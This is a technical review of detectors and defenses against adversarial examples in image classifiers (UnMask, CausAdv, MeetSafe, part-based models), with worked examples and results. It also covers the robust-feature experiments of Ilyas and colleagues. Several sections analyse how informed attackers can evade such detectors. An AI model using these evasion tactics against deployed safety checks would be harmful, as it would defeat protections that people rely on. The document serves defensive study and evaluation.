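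A narrower version of the claim, about the picture instead of the neurons, does hold up. Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, trained a model to predict a bird's attributes from a classifier's internal features, then attacked only the classifier. For a clean photograph of a painted bunting, the model predicted a red belly and a blue head. For the adversarial version, which the classifier labelled a herring gull, it predicted a white belly and a white head. The attack had moved both the classifier's answer and its internal evidence for the attributes towards the wrong class. Part of this may be an artefact, because the attribute model learned from attribute lists for whole species and could have learned to infer a white belly from any general resemblance to a gull.

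Gulshad and colleagues then used a separately trained network to look for the predicted attributes in the photographs. It could locate attributes that the true and wrong species shared, such as brown wings, but not those that belonged only to the wrong species, because they were not in the picture. The first network's internal features supported the wrong answer even though nothing visible in the picture did. AmI could not use this difference because it looked for eyes and noses inside the same network that the attacker had fooled. A separate network gives an independent check on the picture, at least until the attacker targets it too, which Gulshad and colleagues did not try.

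## Object recognition: checking for the parts a predicted object should have

UnMask, a detector for photographs of everyday objects, relies on a separate network of this kind. *UNMASK* (Freitas, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bicycle picture that an attacker has altered until the classifier calls it a bird. A bird should have a beak, wings and a tail. If the separate network finds wheels and a saddle in the same picture, the answer "bird" is probably wrong.

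The whitelist is a table in ordinary words. It covers 20 kinds of object, from aeroplanes to televisions, and marks which of 44 parts each one should have. The parts come from PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs with each object's parts outlined. Freitas and colleagues merged its most detailed categories, such as 18 kinds of leg, into broader ones. Anyone can read and correct this table, unlike AmI's list of neurons.

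UnMask checks whether the picture contains parts that would justify the classifier's decision, but it doesn't examine the classifier's internals, so it can't determine what the decision rested on. A classifier that recognised birds by the blue sky behind them would pass, as long as the birds were in view.

### Comparing the parts found with the parts expected

UnMask handles each picture in four steps:

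1. The classifier names a class.
2. A part finder lists the parts it sees in the same picture. This is a Mask R-CNN, a type of network that outlines and labels each thing it recognises.
3. UnMask looks up the parts that the table gives for the named class, and computes the Jaccard distance between the two lists:

   d = 1 − (number of parts on both lists ÷ number of parts on either list)

4. It flags the picture if d is at or above a threshold t.

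The distance is 0 when the lists match exactly and 1 when they have nothing in common. (One sentence in *UNMASK* reverses the inequality, but the formal statement of the algorithm matches the version here.) After flagging a picture, UnMask also suggests a correction, which is the class whose list best fits the parts found.

Suppose a bird's list has nine parts (beak, eye, foot, head, leg, neck, tail, torso and wing), a cat's list also has nine parts, and a dog's list has the cat's nine plus a muzzle.

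| Picture | Classifier's answer | Parts found | On both lists ÷ on either | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird in full view | Bird | All nine | 9 ÷ 9 | 0 |
| Bird with only its head showing | Bird | Beak, eye, head | 3 ÷ 9 | 0.67 |
| Attacked bicycle | Bird | Wheel, saddle | 0 ÷ 11 | 1 |
| Attacked cat | Dog | All nine cat parts | 9 ÷ 10 | 0.10 |

The bicycle is easy to catch at any threshold. The half-hidden bird is a false positive at a threshold of 0.6 but passes at 0.7. The cat is nearly impossible to catch without false positives. A threshold of 0.1 would catch it, but would also flag every bird with one part hidden, since one missing part in nine gives a distance of 0.11. When two classes have nearly the same parts, an attack that switches the prediction from one to the other changes the distance less than a branch hiding part of a bird does.

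The part finder's mistakes also add to the distance. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed parts and false reports, was 0.56. Freitas and colleagues note that this is in line with Mask R-CNN's performance on other data, but with this error rate many unaltered pictures will have a distance well above zero.

### Tests with attackers who ignored the part finder

Freitas and colleagues trained the part finder on PASCAL-Part and tested UnMask on Flickr photographs, each showing one kind of object. UnMask was defending two standard classifiers, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. The researchers used two attack methods, each with two ways of measuring the perturbation and two budgets, giving eight settings. In all of them, the attacker did not know about UnMask and aimed for any wrong answer, not a particular one.

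The best-known result, a detection rate of 96.75% with a false positive rate of 9.66%, comes from one of the eight settings, on a set of three classes with very different parts. For those classes and DenseNet121, the area under the curve (AUC) ranged from 0.95 to 0.969 across the eight settings. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked picture gets a larger distance than a randomly chosen clean one, so these are good scores. The false positive rate is nearly the same as AmI's, and if attacks were rare, false alarms would likewise far outnumber real ones.

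Even these attacks disturbed the part finder somewhat. On the same three classes with DenseNet121, UnMask's final class was right for 94% of clean pictures. Under one standard attack, it was right for 86% when each pixel could change by 8 steps out of 255, and for 74% at 16 steps. Detection barely changed, with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.958, because the formula gives a distance of 1 when the part finder finds no parts. An attacker therefore gains nothing by stopping it from finding parts, and has to make it report the parts of the wrong object.

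To study similar classes, Freitas and colleagues built four sets of classes whose part lists overlap to different degrees. The last two columns of the table show how often UnMask recovered the right class for ResNet50 under the most effective attack.

| Classes | Parts in total | Overlap | Right class, budget 8/255 | Right class, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | 6.89% | 82% | 68% |
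| 3 | 18 | 50% | 77% | 63% |
| 5 | 34 | 23.53% | 79% | 63% |
| 5 | 34 | 29.41% | 73% | 55% |

They conclude that overlap matters more than the number of classes. Detection was indeed better with five classes at 23.53% overlap than with three at 50%. But detection was worse in the last row than in the second despite lower overlap, so the number of classes, or something else about the sets, must matter too.

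The paper proposes choosing classes that share few parts, arguing that confusing a cat with a dog often matters less than confusing a car with a person. That works for some uses, but a defender can't usually choose the classes. The overlap of 6.89% means that two parts out of 29 are shared, so almost any mistake an attacker caused would result in a class with visibly different parts. With hundreds of classes, including many breeds of dog, an attacker content with any wrong answer would probably often get a closely related class.

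### Whether faking the parts is much harder

Freitas and colleagues argue that an attacker may be able to change the label by subtly altering the pixels, but that changing all the parts at the same time is "much more challenging". If so, UnMask should hold up fairly well against informed attackers too.

The attacker doesn't need all the parts, however. In the bicycle example, suppose the threshold is 0.7 so that the half-hidden bird can pass. If the part finder still reports the wheel and the saddle but also reports four of the nine bird parts, the distance is 1 − 4/11, or 0.64, and the picture passes. Raising the threshold to accept more partly hidden birds also reduces the number of bird parts the attacker has to fake.

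The part finder is also a neural network, and such networks are easy to fool directly. *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) reports results for two object detectors from the same family as Mask R-CNN. A standard attack aimed at the first cut its mean average precision from 33.51% to 0.02%, but the same altered pictures cut that of the second, which was not the target, only from 53.74% to 45.03%. The attacks in UnMask's tests were likewise not aimed at the part finder, whereas an informed attack would be.

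Larger surveys have found similar results. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers 76 segmentation models, which label every pixel of a picture, and finds that standard attacks with a budget of 8/255 make almost all of them fail completely. Some of the survey's 61 object detectors were more robust, mostly those built on large networks. Special training can help, but Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, attacked segmentation models that were supposed to be robust and found most of them far more sensitive than earlier tests had suggested.

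Making a part finder fail is still easier than making it report parts consistent with a false label. The closest evidence on this comes from a different kind of check, which flags objects that don't fit their surroundings, such as a speed limit sign at a junction where a stop sign belongs. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, tested one such detector with its false positive rate set at 10%. It missed 19.92% of successful misclassifications when the attacker ignored the check, and 90.51% when the attacker targeted both the classification and the check. Targeting both fooled the object detector slightly less often, but raised the overall success rate from about 19% to about 80%. Attackers who had to train their own copies of both systems did about as well.

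Yin and colleagues also found that their attacks succeeded less often on pictures with more objects, probably because more things had to be consistent with each other. This supports the argument that extra constraints make an attack harder, though the detector still failed. UnMask instead uses a fixed table and a wholly separate network, so it might do better or worse.

There is a mathematical version of the argument as well. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, protect a road-sign classifier with extra models that look for shapes, colours and contents, and combine them through rules such as "a stop sign is an octagon". In the simplest case they consider, the classifier is always wrong on attacked pictures, and there are two groups of n equally good checks, one group giving evidence for a sign and the other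 against. If each check gives its signal with probability a when it should and b when it shouldn't, the accuracy of the whole system is at least

1 − exp(−2n(a − b)²)

With a − b = 0.3 and n = 20, that is about 97%, even though each check is weak. The proof assumes that the models make mistakes independently, given the true class and whether the input was attacked. Informed attackers try to break this assumption by searching for one alteration that misleads many checks at once. The assumption looks even less safe for UnMask, because a single network finds all the parts.

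In Gürel and colleagues' experiments, the rules raised accuracy on physically altered stop signs from 5% to 87.5%. But the attackers with full access targeted only the main classifier, and those who targeted the whole system worked on an imitation of it. These experiments therefore also leave open whether the defense works against an attacker with full access to the whole system.

*X-Detect* (2023) reports a more favourable result for an explainable detector of adversarial patches, meant for cameras in shops. An attack that took all of the patch detector's settings into account found no patch that both fooled the object detector and evaded the patch detector. The paper concludes that evasion is impossible, but the search's failure to converge is weak evidence for that, because a better search might have succeeded.

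### Part-based models that faced informed attackers

Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, point out that UnMask had not been tested against an attacker who adapts to it, and no such test seems to have been published since. They tested a similar system of their own, in which one network labels the parts of an object and a second, very small network names the object from those labels alone. They trained both networks on attacked pictures. On 11 broad classes, the system was right 85.6% of the time on clean pictures and 39.4% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the system and could change each pixel by up to 8/255. An ordinary network trained the same way was right 74.7% and 37.7% of the time.

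Most of that gain is on clean pictures. When Sitawarin and colleagues trained the same system without any part labels, its accuracy under attack was 39.6%, so the labels had not improved it. But with a different training method, which let them compare models with about the same clean accuracy, the part-based models scored 19.8% to 24.1% under attack, against 7.7% for the ordinary network.

The successful attacks left the outline of each part roughly where it was but changed the label on most of the object's pixels. UnMask's table contains only labels and ignores shape and position, so UnMask relies on the information that was easier to change.

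ROCK, a classifier from Li, Wang and colleagues' *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (2022), does use the position of parts. People wrote rules about which parts must touch, such as a bird's head and torso, and ROCK chooses the class whose rules fit best. It correctly classified 80.7% of photographs of ten kinds of object. When the photographs were altered by a standard attack designed against other networks, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 30% to 50%, depending on which network the attacker had used. Li and colleagues also designed five attacks against ROCK itself. The most effective reduced its accuracy to 28.2% with a budget of only 1/255, and to 8.6% with 2/255.

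Ordinary networks did even worse, scoring 5.4% or less with the smaller budget and 0% with the larger. The written rules account for part of the difference, since a version with the parts but not the rules scored 19.4% and 1.7%. So human knowledge about parts makes an informed attacker's work harder. But an attacker who knew about ROCK did far more damage than one who didn't, even with a quarter of the budget, and UnMask's published results cover only attackers who didn't know about the defense.

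### Writing the table for a thousand classes

Even ROCK's figures may be too high. Xiao Li, who led that work, later warned in *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) that one step in ROCK blocks the gradients attackers normally follow, which can make a model look more robust than it is. That paper extends part lists to the thousand classes of ImageNet, the standard collection for object recognition.

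Writing a whitelist by hand takes a lot of work. Fifty people spent about 8,000 hours outlining parts in 91,000 pictures, and the team took the outlines for another 9,000 from an older collection. To decide which parts an object such as a hammer has, the team consulted Wikidata, a public database of facts. Where that gave no clear answer, they asked volunteers which parts mattered for recognising the object. Some objects, such as flatworms, have no obvious parts. The flatworm's only listed part is the whole flatworm, so a detector that checks for it is just a second classifier.

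The lists are short, with about three parts per class on average, and 46% of the pictures show only one or two outlined parts. On a list of three, one hidden part gives a distance of 0.33 and two give 0.67, so UnMask's measure would become very coarse. Part finders haven't become precise enough to make up for this. One trained on the new data reached an average precision of 37.2%, or 58.6% under a more lenient standard for how well the outlines must match. These figures rose to 40.7% and 64.4% when the researchers ruled out parts that didn't belong to the object's true class. A detector can't do the same, because it has only the classifier's prediction. If it looked only for bird parts whenever the classifier predicted "bird", it would be more likely to find them, even if the prediction was wrong.

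Li's team used the part labels only to train their new model, not to check its predictions. The model learns to outline parts alongside its main task, and the team removes that ability before use. On a thousand classes with an attack budget of 4/255, it classified 39.1% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 38.1% for the same network trained without part labels.

Two detectors from 2026 cross-check predictions without a table of parts. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares an object detector with a segmentation model and counts an object as consistent only if both put it in the same place and give it the same label. This avoids the problem of hidden parts, because both models receive the same image. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a model trained on pictures and text together to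 measure how strongly a picture matches a range of general descriptions, separate from the class names, and looks for unusual patterns in the scores. The defender no longer has to decide which parts each object should have, but also loses a list that a person could read and correct.

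## Image classifiers: lists of critical internal features for each class

A defender can take the list of critical features for each class from the classifier's own internal units, instead of writing out the parts of a thousand kinds of object. Two recent detectors do this automatically, without labelled object parts. *CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024) looks for the units that support a decision and needs only clean pictures to find them. *MeetSafe* (Stenhuis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for the units that react most strongly to an attack, so it also needs adversarial pictures.

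### Removing one filter at a time

Most image classifiers contain layers of filters, which are small pattern detectors that the network applies all over the picture. Filters in early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and those in late layers to more complex ones. CausAdv uses only the last of these layers. It removes one filter, leaves the others alone, and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls:

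CI = P − P′

P is the probability with every filter in place, and P′ is the probability without this one. Debbi calls the difference the filter's counterfactual information. This applies the removal method of attribution to filters instead of pixels. Debbi's earlier paper, *Causal Explanation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, scored filters in a similar way to locate the important parts of a picture and to prune filters that mattered little.

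Filters with a positive score are the causal features of the picture. A score of zero means removing the filter changed nothing, and a negative score means the filter supported another class.

Each class also has a prototype, which is the picture that the network assigns to the class with the most confidence. The prototype's causal filters act as the whitelist for that class. CausAdv has four tests, and treats a picture as suspicious if

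- it has no causal filters, or very few;
- its scores correlate poorly with those of the predicted class's prototype;
- it has unusually few filters with a score of exactly zero; or
- its highest-scoring filters are not among the prototype's highest-scoring ones.

(The formal definition of the last test in *CausAdv* has the condition backwards, but the experiments match the version here.)

One picture is a weak basis for a whitelist, since a bird in flight and a bird on a branch may well activate different filters. *Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) builds each class's list from many pictures. It works backwards from the network's answer, marks the neurons that contributed most in each layer, and pools the marked neurons over all correctly classified training pictures of the class. The pooled list nearly stopped growing after about 100 pictures. Ptolemy's lists may also separate similar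 classes better than UnMask's lists of parts. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, no two lists were more than 44% similar.

### A worked example with five filters

Suppose a network has five filters, each of which adds a number to a score s for "bird", and the probability of "bird" is 1/(1 + e^−s). In the prototype, the filters add 2, 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so s is 3 and the probability is 0.95. Removing filter 1 lowers s to 1 and the probability to 0.73, so filter 1 has a CI of 0.22.

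| Picture | Added to s by filters 1 to 5 | Probability of "bird" | CI of filters 1 to 5 | Correlation with prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird prototype | 2, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0.95 | 0.22, 0.07, 0.03, 0, −0.02 | 1 |
| Another clean bird | 1.5, 1, 0, 0.5, −1 | 0.88 | 0.26, 0.15, 0, 0.06, −0.07 | 0.91 |
| Attacked cat | −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1.5, 1 | 0.92 | −0.03, 0, 0.04, 0.19, 0.11 | −0.76 |
| Attacked cat, pushed further | 4, 4, 6, 8, 8 | 1.00 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Undefined |

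The classifier's "bird" answer for the first attacked cat comes from filters 4 and 5, whereas for both real birds it comes mainly from filters 1 and 2. The correlation test and a comparison of the top two filters both detect the attack easily.

In the last row, the attacker has raised the score to 30. Removing any one filter still leaves at least 22, and the probability stays at 1 to nine decimal places. Every filter therefore scores zero even though all five support the answer, which is the usual weakness of removing features one at a time. The picture fails the test for causal filters but passes the test for filters with a score of zero, because it has plenty of them.

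### What CausAdv caught

Debbi describes most of the attacks on CausAdv as white-box, but here the term refers only to the attacker's knowledge of the classifier. None of the attacks took the filter scores into account, so the tests included no attacker who knew about the detector.

Three of the attacks, FGSM, BIM and PGD, follow the sign of the gradient, as do two of the attacks in AmI's tests. FGSM takes a single step, while BIM and PGD take several smaller ones. Later tests also included the Carlini and Wagner attack, and Square, which uses only the classifier's outputs.

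Debbi first tried 300 ImageNet pictures with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The test for causal filters caught every BIM picture and nothing else. PGD is nearly the same attack, but its pictures kept their causal filters until Debbi doubled the budget to 16/255. Almost all the scores then fell to zero, and the test caught every PGD picture too. This is probably because the attack had made the network overconfident, as described in the last row of the table. If so, an attacker can avoid detection by stopping sooner, since PGD already fooled the classifier every time at 8/255.

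For the correlation test, Debbi compared each picture with all thousand prototypes and accepted it if the predicted class was among the five best matches. Of the 300 clean pictures, 169 passed, and the classifier had misclassified 64 of the 131 that failed. Of the 300 pictures from the untargeted PGD attack, which aims for any wrong answer, 183 passed, so the test accepted attacked pictures slightly more often than clean ones.

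This result fits poorly with Debbi's view that causal filters are robust features, because PGD seems to have activated many of the filters that the network normally relies on to predict the wrong class.

A later version of the paper reports the correlation test on 6,000 ImageNet pictures. The detector flagged 29.82% of the clean ones. Where a cell below has two figures, the first is for attacks aimed at a particular wrong class and the second is for attacks aimed at any wrong class.

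| Attack | Attacks that fooled the classifier | Attacked pictures that CausAdv flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91%, 94% | 91%, 82% |
| PGD | 93%, 90% | 86%, 83% |
| BIM | 93%, 96% | 100%, 100% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 33%, 36% | 66%, 68% |
| Square | 58% | 66% |

The rate for untargeted PGD rose from 39% in the small test to 83% here, a jump too large to be due to chance. The attack's settings may have changed, since its success rate also fell from 100% to about 90%.

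The percentages in the last column include failed attacks, which makes some of them nearly impossible to interpret. The targeted Carlini and Wagner attack failed on 66.8% of the pictures, and CausAdv flagged 66.1%, so the detector could have caught all of the successful attacks or none of them. The problem is worse for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Targeted BIM succeeded on 6% of those pictures while CausAdv flagged 88%, so at least 93% of the flags were for failed attacks. The detection rate for successful attacks matters most, though a defender may also want to know about failed ones.

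False positives on CIFAR-10 were 10.14%, about the same as for AmI and UnMask. The ImageNet rate is three times that.

Debbi also compares CausAdv with feature squeezing and three other defences, which score between 0% and 31% on the same attacks. Those scores seem to measure how often each defence recovered the correct class, not how often it flagged an attack, so they don't show that CausAdv is the better detector.

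Debbi suggests that when one of CausAdv's tests misses an attack, another may catch it. But a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect has to run all of them, and each adds false positives. In one setting, the test for shared top filters caught all but 16 of the untargeted PGD pictures, but it also flagged 4,600 of the 6,000 clean pictures, a false positive rate of 77%.

### How MeetSafe picks ten features

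MeetSafe starts with clean pictures and makes an FGSM version of each. It then takes a random pool of up to 500 internal features, usually from a late layer, and measures how far each one moves:

U = average over all pictures of |clean activity − attacked activity| ÷ σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the feature's activity. A Z-score is a distance from the mean in standard deviations, so U is the average gap between the clean and attacked Z-scores. A feature with σ = 0.5 whose activity typically changes by 1.5 has U = 3. A feature with σ = 4 whose activity typically changes by 4 has U = 1, even though the change is larger. MeetSafe keeps the ten features with the highest U.

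MeetSafe monitors the same ten features for every class because attacks disturb them. It doesn't require a decision to rest on them, as a whitelist of trusted features would.

To check a new picture, MeetSafe computes three numbers.

1. The first is a density, which shows whether clean pictures with similar values of the ten features are common. MeetSafe finds the eight nearest clean pictures and divides eight by the sum of the distances to them, so an average distance of 2 gives a density of 0.5. To smooth out accidents, no distance counts as less than that neighbour's own distance to its eighth-nearest neighbour. MeetSafe repeats the calculation on random subsets of the features and combines the results.
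2. The second comes from feature squeezing, and is the largest change in the classifier's output when MeetSafe blurs the picture or reduces its colour depth.
3. The third, called whitening, measures the variance of the picture's components along certain directions computed from the training pictures. MeetSafe again uses FGSM pictures to choose the directions.

A Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a blend of overlapping bell curves, then learns how these three numbers are distributed for clean pictures. MeetSafe flags an input if its numbers are less likely than those of 90% of clean pictures, which sets the false positive rate at about 10%.

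### An informed attack that did worse than an unaware one

Stenhuis and colleagues use "white-box" in a stricter sense than Debbi. Their "gray-box" attacker doesn't know about the defence, whereas their white-box attacker has perfect information about the whole system. The white-box attack extends the Carlini and Wagner search to simultaneously minimise the size of the change, the classifier's preference for the right answer, and the amount by which the picture exceeds the detector's threshold. This is a real attempt at an informed attack, which AmI's and UnMask's designers never made.

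The table compares accuracy under the ordinary Carlini and Wagner attack with accuracy under the informed version. Half the pictures are clean and half are attacked, so random guessing would score 50%. All the classifiers had special training intended to make them more robust or to make attacks on them easier to detect.

| Pictures and classifier | Accuracy, unaware attacker | Accuracy, informed attacker |
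|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), ResNet-50 | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-13 | 80.3% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| STL-10 (larger pictures, ten classes), ResNet-50 | 51.7% | 61.9% |

*Leveraging Feature Extraction to Detect Adversarial Examples* (Stenhuis, 2024), the master's thesis that introduced MeetSafe, gives the same informed results for ResNet-50, rounded to 99%, 75% and 62%.

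These accuracies are higher than the share of attacks the system stopped, because they also count clean pictures, at least 90% of which passed. An accuracy of 74.5% therefore means that the system stopped between 49% and 59% of informed attacks. On STL-10 it stopped between 24% and 34%. These ranges also count an attack as stopped if the classifier still gave the right answer.

In three of the four rows, the attacker who knew about MeetSafe did worse than the one who didn't. An informed attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge and run the ordinary attack, so the search must have missed attacks that were available. This may be partly because reducing a picture's colour depth involves rounding, which hides the gradients that such a search follows. Whitening alone scored 79.2% against informed attackers on CIFAR-10, which also suggests a weak search. Stenhuis and colleagues call this score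 surprising, because Carlini and Wagner had broken whitening in 2017. The informed results are best read as upper limits on how well MeetSafe would do against a competent attacker.

The ten chosen features contributed little. When Stenhuis and colleagues used only the density score from those features, accuracy against informed attackers was 51.6% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50 and 50.7% on STL-10, though it was 94% on MNIST. They also repeated the unaware attacks on CIFAR-10, removing one score from MeetSafe at a time. Against the Carlini and Wagner attack, accuracy fell by 5 percentage points without the ten features, compared with 19 without whitening and 20 without feature squeezing. Against FGSM, the attack used to select the features, accuracy rose by nearly 3 points without them.

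### Choosing the list with adversarial examples or without

MeetSafe uses adversarial examples to choose its features but fits its model of normal behaviour to clean pictures alone. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, with a separate list for each class. Each list is a set of paths through the network, and each path has one neuron per layer. They start with a random path, swap one neuron at a time, and keep the swap if the path then catches more of the known anomalies while still passing 95% of normal pictures. They ran the search once with a mixture of attacks and once with FGSM alone.

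A search like this finds features that reveal known attacks, but they may not reveal new ones. How well the detector works on a new attack seems to depend on how closely that attack is related to the ones it was trained on. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a detector that was trained on FGSM images and averaged 99.8% accuracy on other gradient-based attacks. Its macro-F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, was 84% on TIPIM, an attack that produces a different kind of perturbation. When the detector was trained on an attack more closely related to TIPIM, the score was 98%.

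MeetSafe's accuracy dropped much more on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. With an ordinarily trained classifier, MeetSafe was 95.4% accurate against FGSM and 55.3% against Carlini and Wagner. Some of the gap has other causes. FGSM always changes a picture by the full amount allowed, so its changes are larger and easier to detect. The classifier also got 42% of the clean pictures wrong, and the Carlini and Wagner attack could leave those unaltered. A perfect detector would therefore have scored only about 79% on that attack, but 55.3% is still close to guessing.

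Training a detector on more attacks helps it detect those attacks, but doesn't test whether it can handle a new one. *NeuroTrace* (2026) tests the two abilities separately. It first trains its detector on a mixture of attacks and tests it on each of them, a setup the paper declines to call "attack-agnostic". In a separate test, it trains the detector only on attacks with full access to the classifier and tests it on black-box attacks, and vice versa.

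Using clean data alone avoids the problem of choosing attacks. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) says this approach is usually chosen because it generalises better and needs fewer resources. But it tends to make a detector less sensitive to known attacks. *SpaNN* (2025), a detector of adversarial patches, was generally more accurate when trained on attacked pictures than on clean pictures and random inputs. CausAdv's results fit this pattern loosely. Its prototypes are built without using any attack, and the same prototypes work against all five, but its detection rate on ImageNet varies from 66% to 100%. The clean data also aren't enough to determine which of its four tests to use. For instance, the test for filters with a score of zero was useful on CIFAR-10 but useless on ImageNet.

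Comparisons between standard attacks provide little evidence about an informed attacker, and *GraphRectify* (2026) lists attacks that account for the detector as a separate requirement. A short list chosen with adversarial examples may be especially easy to evade. For small changes, keeping ten internal features steady imposes roughly ten conditions on the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, which leaves the attacker more than 3,000 independent ways to change it. That would explain why MeetSafe's ten features did no better than chance against informed attackers on CIFAR-10.

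Longer lists from clean data impose more conditions on an input. Gan and colleagues report that Ptolemy withstood attacks designed to defeat it. Its lists come only from clean pictures, but a small trained classifier makes the final decision from the similarity score. Training such a classifier normally requires examples of attacks.

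## Separating robust features from fragile ones during training

Ordinary training doesn't favour robust features over fragile ones, which a small change to the input can reverse. A list of the units that matter most to an ordinary classifier is therefore only as trustworthy as the features the classifier learned. For this reason, some researchers have tried to separate robust features from fragile ones during training. The theory comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who tested whether they could separate the two in real photographs.

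### Training on one kind of feature at a time

They first built a training set that kept mainly robust features. To do this, they used a network that had gone through adversarial training, in which the trainer alters every picture to fool the network before the network learns from it. For each original picture, such as one of a horse, they took a random training picture, perhaps of a truck, and altered it until it produced nearly the same activity in the network's last layer of features as the horse did. The altered picture went into the new training set with the label "horse". Features that the network did not use stayed roughly as they were in the truck picture, and because that picture was chosen at random, they no longer predicted the label.

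Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on the usual CIFAR-10 photographs. As a control, they built a second set of pictures using an ordinary network instead of the adversarially trained one. The budgets below limit the total change to a picture, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its 3,072 numbers. A budget of 0.5, spread evenly, allows a change of about 0.009 to each number on a scale from 0 to 1.

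| Training | Accuracy on clean photographs | Under attack, budget 0.25 | Under attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust-feature pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control pictures | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Changing only the training pictures raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%, still far below the 82% of the network that supplied the features. Part of the gap arises because the constructed pictures differ from real ones. When the training pictures were built from random noise, accuracy under the weaker attack was 62.49% on new pictures made the same way and 48.27% on ordinary photographs.

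The control pictures tend to look like the ones they started from, so most of their labels would look wrong to a person. A network trained on these pictures and labels still classified 87.68% of real photographs correctly.

The other main experiment tested fragile features more directly. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture, within a budget of 0.5, until an ordinary classifier put it in a wrong class, then labelled the picture with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", even though a person would see nothing cat-like in it. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

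When the wrong classes were chosen at random, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every class took the label of the next one, so all the cats became "deer" and all the deer became "dogs". A network that learned from the visible animals would call a real cat a deer. The new network gave the correct answer for 43.7% of real photographs and the shifted answer for 16.2%. When an adversarially trained network guided the alterations instead, the new network gave the correct answer for 5.8% and the shifted answer for 65.5%, as expected if the alterations no longer contained useful fragile features. On larger photographs in nine broad classes, the new network was right 87.9% of the time in the random version and 64.4% in the shifted version.

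### What this means for a whitelist

Fragile features predict the label, so leaving them off a whitelist lowers accuracy. In the table, adversarial training, which discourages a network from using these features, nearly doubled the error rate on clean photographs, from 4.75% to 9.17%. Training on the robust-feature pictures tripled the original rate. A detector that leaves the classifier unchanged produces false positives instead, as in the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues.

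With more computing power, robust training loses less accuracy on clean images, but it still loses some. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network on 500 million pictures, most of them synthetic. It reached 93.68% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, where the best ordinary networks score close to 100%, and 73.71% when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 8/255. The loss may also matter for medical images, where *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that useful but fragile features are common.

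Excluding fragile features doesn't always reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues give an artificial example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered photographs on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, because fragile features cause the ordinary networks to make errors. But ordinary training would not favour fragile features if they caused errors more often than they helped.

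The other consequence is that a feature is robust only relative to a stated budget. The network trained on robust-feature pictures lost more than half its remaining accuracy when the budget rose from 0.25 to 0.5. With a max-norm budget of 0.5, no feature is robust, because the attacker can turn every pixel the same mid-grey. All pictures then become identical, so no feature can predict a label.

In a theoretical model with two normally distributed classes, Ilyas and colleagues proved that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the one implied by the data. A direction in which the classes differ reliably but only slightly is useful for classification but easy to attack with a small change. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely less on such directions as the allowed change grows.

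### Objections and later refinements

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned the experiment with randomly chosen wrong labels. An attack that pushes a dog towards "cat" may also add a very faint trace of a robust cat feature, and a new network could learn from that trace. Goh found that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* by pointing to the version with shifted labels, where the visible animal is strong evidence for the wrong answer and a faint trace can't outweigh it. That seems a good answer to this objection.

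Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that not all adversarial inputs exploit useful features. He searched for changes that fooled one network but not ten similar ones. These attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time, but made a newly trained network give the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment with them, the resulting network classified only 2.5% of real photographs correctly, so the changes had contained almost nothing useful to learn. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and said they had never meant to claim that useful features explain every adversarial input.

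Nakkiran's comparison run also weakens the idea that networks generally prefer fragile features. With an ordinary attack and a max-norm budget of 8/255, the new network gave the correct answer for 23.7% of photographs and the shifted answer, which matches the visible content, for 40.4%, reversing the original ordering. The fragile features were still useful, but the attack affected which kind of feature the network relied on more.

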